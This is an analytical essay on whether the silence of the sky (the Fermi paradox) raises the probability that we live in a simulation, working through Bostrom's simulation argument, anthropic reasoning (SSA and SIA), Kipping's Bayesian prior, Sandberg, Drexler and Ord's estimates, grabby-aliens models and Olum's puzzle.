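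Turchin and colleagues describe simulators whose purpose is to study the question of aliens. Any alien civilization that finds no sign of others has a Fermi paradox of its own. It could investigate by simulating many possible civilizations, including ones quite unlike itself, to learn how common each kind is likely to be and what becomes of it. Turchin and colleagues call this a Fermi simulation, and humanity might be one of the civilizations being simulated.

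Simulators would have reason to leave other civilizations out if they wanted to see what one does when left to itself. If they wanted to know what happens when civilizations meet, they would have to put at least two in the same simulation. The Fermi simulation is therefore a better explanation of why someone would simulate us than of why we see nobody else.

### How such a simulation would end

The makers of a Fermi simulation would pick starting conditions that make a catastrophe likely. For example, they could simulate a nuclear arms race between two powers many times and count how often it led to a war from which the civilization never recovered. Turchin and colleagues think it would be reasonable to simulate the period from the start of the twentieth century to the arrival of self-improving AI, a span they put at about 150 years. A simulation that began in 1900 would be over by about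 2050. It would end either in the catastrophe or when the makers got their answer and switched it off, and the inhabitants would fare much the same in both cases.

Miller and Turchin similarly predict that their paperclip maximizer would end or reset the simulation once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure that they will never build one. In a later open letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, they argue that humans might notice the machine's blind spots and that keeping us running would use very little of its resources.

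Pieri argues from his formula for the computation a simulation needs that ours would end early. Doubling the running time takes as much computation as doubling the size of the detailed region, so short simulations should outnumber long ones, down to the minimum time in which something interesting can happen. He expects simulators to wait for a milestone, record the result, shut the simulation down and start again. On this view, no other civilizations would ever appear, and the simulation would end before we could spread through space ourselves.

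Turchin and colleagues think the most likely of the causes they consider is that the simulation overloads the simulators' computers, especially once the people inside start running simulations of their own. They point out that the Bitcoin network alone was performing around 10²³ operations per second in 2019 and that a simulator couldn't easily fake the results. That load would be negligible for Bostrom's planet-sized computer, though. Simulations inside simulations are a more serious burden, since each could contain civilizations that run more of them.

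They are less worried that the simulators would shut us down for discussing the possibility that we are simulated. Any realistic simulation of the twenty-first century would include some people who suspect they are in one, and people had discussed the idea for about twenty years without incident. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because nobody in a simulation that had ended would be around to report it. The same problem affects Pieri's forecast. His examples of milestones include the first humans, the control of fire and the first communicating civilizations. We have passed all three and are still here, but so would anyone else who was able to check the forecast.

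## Does the silence make it more likely that we are simulated?

The silence is evidence for the simulation hypothesis only if people inside simulations are more likely to observe it than people outside. How much it should raise the hypothesis's probability also depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. To estimate that prior probability, we need the step in Bostrom's argument that turns a count of people into a probability.

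### Counting observers

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation*, Bostrom writes f_P for the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive long enough to be able to run ancestor simulations. He writes f_I for the fraction of those that want to, and N_I for the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people like us who are simulated is

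f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

Suppose one civilization in a thousand survives (f_P = 0.001), one survivor in a thousand is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.001), and each interested civilization runs a billion of them (N_I = 1,000,000,000). The product is 1,000, so 1,000 out of every 1,001 people are simulated. Since N_I could be enormous, the simulation argument concludes that at least one of three things is true: f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or the fraction of people who are simulated (f_sim) is close to 1.

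Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to turn the fraction of people who are simulated into a probability that you are. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you can't tell from your own experiences whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't had your genome sequenced, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. He adds that if everyone bet according to this principle, most people would win.

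The principle covers only how to divide your credence among the people in a given world. Two stronger rules also bear on which world is actual, and they give different answers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers of your kind. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favors hypotheses on which there are more such observers.

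Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates SIA with an example from John Leslie and Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On SSA this favors heads by 100 to 1, because only 1% of the people in the tails world are in those rooms. On SIA the larger population makes tails 100 times more likely to begin with, so the two effects cancel and you should think heads and tails equally likely.

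### How likely was it before we looked?

Bostrom has never claimed that the third alternative, the simulation hypothesis, is the probable one. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence "roughly evenly" among the three, which would give the simulation hypothesis about a third. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), he called something like 20% quite reasonable. In his 2025 FAQ, he speaks of a "substantial probability" but says he tends to avoid giving a number because it could suggest false precision.

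The Columbia astronomer David Kipping tried to calculate one. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gives it the same prior probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody does, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, there are N simulated worlds and one real one, so our chance of being in the real one is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

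P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)).

With one simulated world, the probability that we are simulated is 25%. With a thousand it is 49.95%, and it never reaches 50%.

Kipping calls one half the most generous figure possible, but it follows from the even split he started with. If he had given Bostrom's three alternatives a third each, his ceiling would have been a third. He does correct the popular claim that the odds are a billion to one that we are simulated, which assumes that somebody runs the simulations. His calculation also implies that if we started running such simulations ourselves, we should become almost certain that we are simulated, because that would rule out the hypothesis that nobody runs them.

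Harris disputes this in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. Each simulation that contains further simulations puts more load on the finite computers in base reality. A civilization that can't rule out being simulated therefore has to worry that its own simulation, or one run by its simulated people, will overload them. Its simulators might also shut it down first to protect themselves. Harris concludes that advanced civilizations would avoid running simulations in order to preserve themselves, which supports Bostrom's second alternative. If we managed to run a simulation, that would count against the version of the hypothesis in which our own simulation doesn't permit others inside it.

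This is a reason to lower the prior, though probably not by much. The restraint would have to be nearly universal. If a tenth of civilizations survive and one survivor in a million ignores the danger and runs a billion simulations, Bostrom's formula still makes 99% of people simulated. The fear also undermines itself, since a civilization that expected everyone to refrain would have no reason to think it was simulated, and so no reason to refrain. (Harris credits a related point about the instability of this decision to the philosopher Preston Greene.)

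### Updating on the silence

With a prior in hand, Bayes' theorem says what the silence adds:

P(sim | silence) / P(real | silence) = [P(sim) / P(real)] × [P(silence | sim) / P(silence | real)].

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the prior probability that we are simulated is Bostrom's 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that 90% of simulated people would see an empty sky. If an unsimulated civilization had a 1% chance of seeing an empty sky, the silence would multiply the odds by 90 and raise the probability that we are simulated to about 96%. If that chance were 40%, the silence would multiply the odds by 2.25 and raise the probability to only 36%.

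So the answer depends largely on how surprising the silence would be in a real universe, which *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* estimates. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord begin with a toy case in which the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Replacing each factor with its average, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of finding that galaxy empty is then less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if the calculation keeps the uncertainty about each factor, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%, because a few of the factors may be very small at once.

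When they do the same with real scientific uncertainties, most of them about how easily life begins, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking the silence into account. If we are alone in the observable universe, it is certain to be silent, so the chance of silence on this model is at least 38%.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at 38% before taking the silence into account, and at between 39% and 85% afterwards, depending on which observation is used. We can also use these figures to work out the chance of making each observation in a real universe, by dividing 38% by the new probability.

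| What we observe | Chance of this in a real universe | Probability that we are simulated (20% prior, 90% of simulated people observe it) |
|---|---|---|
| No civilization among 1,000 nearby stars | 97% | 19% |
| No type III civilization in surveyed galaxies | 70% | 24% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 45% | 33% |

All three observations hold at once, so the chance of the full silence is between 38% and 45%. That puts the probability that we are simulated between 33% and 37%, close to the second made-up case. Using the spread of published guesses instead allows a higher probability. Sandberg and his colleagues found that these guesses imply only a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, so the silence could raise the probability that we are simulated from 20% to as much as 69%.

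A radio search that finds nothing is also weak evidence because we would probably miss any one civilization's signal. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (Civiletti, 2025) puts the chance of detecting it at about 0.6 × δ/R, where R is the radius of the Milky Way and δ is the distance between the first and last waves the civilization sent. The formula applies when δ is small compared with R. A civilization that transmitted for 1,000 years leaves a shell of radio waves 1,000 light years thick. If the Galaxy's radius is 50,000 light years, our chance of detecting that signal is 1.2%. Even with a hundred such civilizations, there would be a 30% chance of detecting none of them.

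The main challenge to the 38% comes from people who accept SIA. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord draw no conclusion from the fact that we exist, whereas under SIA our existence is evidence that life is common. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this to the possibility that life spreads between stars. If life can spread this way, there might be a billion times as many civilizations, so under SIA we should expect to live in such a universe even if life rarely begins from scratch. The silence would then be harder to explain.

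But a universe with many civilizations can still look empty. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook models civilizations that expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. They travel almost as fast as their own light, so they arrive with little warning. In the scenario that best fits our observations, about 7,000 of them appear in a volume the size of the observable universe. They already control 22% of it and their light has reached 35%, so nearly two thirds of that volume still has a silent sky. The median time until they become visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years. Cook is almost certain on SIA that many such civilizations lie within the region we could one day affect, and about 85% confident on SSA that none do. He doesn't find our present silence strange in either case, which leaves little for a simulation to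 explain.

### Faithful copies

The 90% is the least well supported number in the example, because it depends on what simulators want. Simulators who enjoy stories about aliens would include them more often, which would lower the figure. If only 20% of simulated people saw an empty sky, against 40% of real ones, the silence would reduce the probability that we are simulated from 20% to 11%.

A faithful ancestor simulation copies the sky that the simulators' ancestors saw, so its inhabitants see silence exactly when the originals did. Silence is then equally likely in the copy and the original, so the ratio is 1 and the silence is not evidence for either. If nine simulations in ten are faithful and the rest each have a 90% chance of a silent sky, the posterior probability that we are simulated falls from 96% to 71% in the first made-up case and from 36% to 22%, barely above the prior, in the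 second.

The silence may make it slightly more likely that we are simulated. A civilization with a galaxy to itself has more room for computers, so histories with an empty sky might make up a larger share of simulated histories than of real ones. Either way, if our simulation faithfully copies a real history, the silence in base reality still needs an explanation.

### Invented skies

An unfaithful simulation avoids this problem, since its makers could have left aliens out of a world modeled on one that had them. But then we can't use our astronomy to learn what base reality is like. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that this kind of doubt also undermines Bostrom's argument, which requires that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computers but none about whether we are simulated, and so none that we have real human hands. Birch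 finds it odd to trust our physics about planet-sized computers while doubting that our hands are real.

Birch also rejects Bostrom's reply that if we are simulated, the third alternative is already true. We might be simulated in a world where simulating one person takes a computer the size of a galaxy. Almost everyone would then be real even though we weren't. Birch illustrates the problem by adapting the DNA analogy. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also know that only non-carriers reliably get the true figure. It is no longer clear that you should be at least 60% confident that you carry it.

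Birch is right that this breaks the simple link between the fraction and the credence, but it may not lower the credence much. In a world where simulations are that difficult, very few people are simulated, so most of the probability that we are simulated should come from worlds where simulations are easy.

The update on the silence holds up better than the argument for the prior. We estimate how likely silence is in a real universe by supposing that the universe is real, in which case our telescopes are reliable. Estimating how likely silence is in a simulation requires knowing about the simulators' purposes, which astronomy could not have told us anyway. The explanation is weakened, however, because the hypothesis would account for why we see nobody but leave us no grounds for thinking that base reality had a Fermi paradox at all.

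### Does silence mean that nobody survives?

The silence is also evidence about f_P. The sky may be empty because civilizations destroy themselves before they can spread, and such civilizations wouldn't survive to run simulations either. In the FAQ, Bostrom accepts that evidence of hazards which destroy practically every advanced civilization would make the simulation hypothesis less likely.

Suppose his three alternatives start out equally likely, and the chance of silence is 90% if civilizations die young, 90% if we are simulated, and 40% if civilizations survive but don't run simulations. The silence then raises the probabilities of early extinction and of the simulation hypothesis from 33% to 41% each, and lowers the probability of survival without simulations from 33% to 18%.

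However, the silence may be only weak evidence about whether civilizations survive. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds that accounting for the silence reduces the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but reduces the median lifetime of civilizations by a factor of 2 at most. The first estimate falls more because we know so little about the origin of life. Rare life would not change Bostrom's formula, because f_P is the fraction of existing civilizations that survive, however few there are.

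SIA seems to reverse this. It favors universes with many civilizations at our stage, and since we see none that have spread, something must stop them later. Katja Grace drew this conclusion in 2010, and Xu, working from interviews with Carl Shulman, calls it the SIA Doomsday Argument. Xu objects that the argument counts only people on real planets. A civilization that colonized many galaxies could simulate far more people in our position than would ever live on young planets, perhaps a trillion times as many per galaxy. SIA would then favor a universe with such a civilization by a trillion to one over a universe in which every civilization dies young. In the online discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook agrees and says that SIA no longer implies doom once he includes simulations of people like us in his model.

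For someone who accepts SIA, then, the silence hardly matters, because the number of possible simulated people has already settled the question. Xu doesn't recommend reasoning this way. The standard objection is Bostrom's story of a philosopher who tells physicists to cancel their experiment because one of their two theories implies a trillion times as many observers and so must be true.

### Olum's puzzle

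In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), the cosmologist Ken Olum reached a version of the Fermi paradox by counting people instead of looking for aliens. He starts from a galaxy with 10¹¹ stars, about 1% of which have a planet fit to colonize. If each of those 10⁹ planets has Earth's population of roughly 10¹⁰, a civilization that fills its galaxy has 10¹⁹ members. In an infinite universe, some civilizations have done this. Even if 90% of civilizations are as small as ours, only one person in a hundred million belongs to a small one. On SSA, we should therefore expect to belong to a large civilization, but we don't.

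The puzzle gets worse if some civilizations fill millions of galaxies, or use all of their stars' energy to support a billion times as many people around each star.

Olum argues that science depends on the idea that we should expect to be typical. In an infinite universe, some physicists will, by bad luck, never detect a particle that their accelerators should have produced many times. Unless we assume that we aren't among them, we can never rule out a theory by failing to see what it predicts. He also argues against counting civilizations instead of people, which would make ours typical. If you join an experiment that has equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000, you should expect to be in a group of 1,000. The explanation he finds most reasonable is that many obstacles combine to make large civilizations rare. Nine obstacles, each passed by one civilization in ten, would be enough,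 though he calls even that something of a stretch.

In *Too Early?*, Ćirković replies that large civilizations are rare now but will become more common. Gamma-ray bursts were more frequent in the past and kept sterilizing parts of galaxies, so few civilizations have had time to grow. In his model, the probability that a small civilization has become large rises with time t as 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ measures how long the universe stays hostile.

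This seems right, but Ćirković doesn't say how large τ has to be. With Olum's numbers, τ must be about a hundred million times the age of the Galaxy to give us even a fifty-fifty chance of being in a small civilization. Gamma-ray bursts can't cause a delay that long. Ćirković mentions that there could be several hard steps in a row, which would work better, since eight steps that each have a one in ten chance of having happened by now are enough. That is close to Olum's own answer. Pimbblet's *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, another reply, depends on how to define a civilization and still concludes that part of our theoretical understanding of the universe must be at fault.

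Olum mentions the simulation hypothesis in one sentence, as a radical version of the idea that nobody can colonize a galaxy, since the rest of the universe wouldn't exist. But simulations could answer his puzzle even if huge civilizations are common. We might belong to one without knowing it, as simulated people on its computers. To have as many simulated people as its 10¹⁹ members, the civilization would have to simulate 100 million human histories of 100 billion lives each. On Bostrom's estimates, one planet-sized computer could do that in under two minutes. A person who seems to live in a small civilization would then be typical, provided that the simulators mostly simulate small ones, which Pieri's Simplicity Assumption would give them a reason to do.

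Olum considers a similar idea, that we are a lost colony of a large civilization, and rejects it because civilizations that broke up into isolated colonies would expand more slowly than united ones. Simulations wouldn't slow a civilization's expansion if they used only a small share of its computers, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

If the puzzle is sound, it favors the simulation hypothesis by a factor that could reach a hundred million, compared with about two for the silence. It also requires a stronger premise. Bostrom's indifference principle applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to, and we know that we don't appear to live in a galaxy-wide civilization. A reader can therefore accept the simulation argument without being surprised that our civilization is small.
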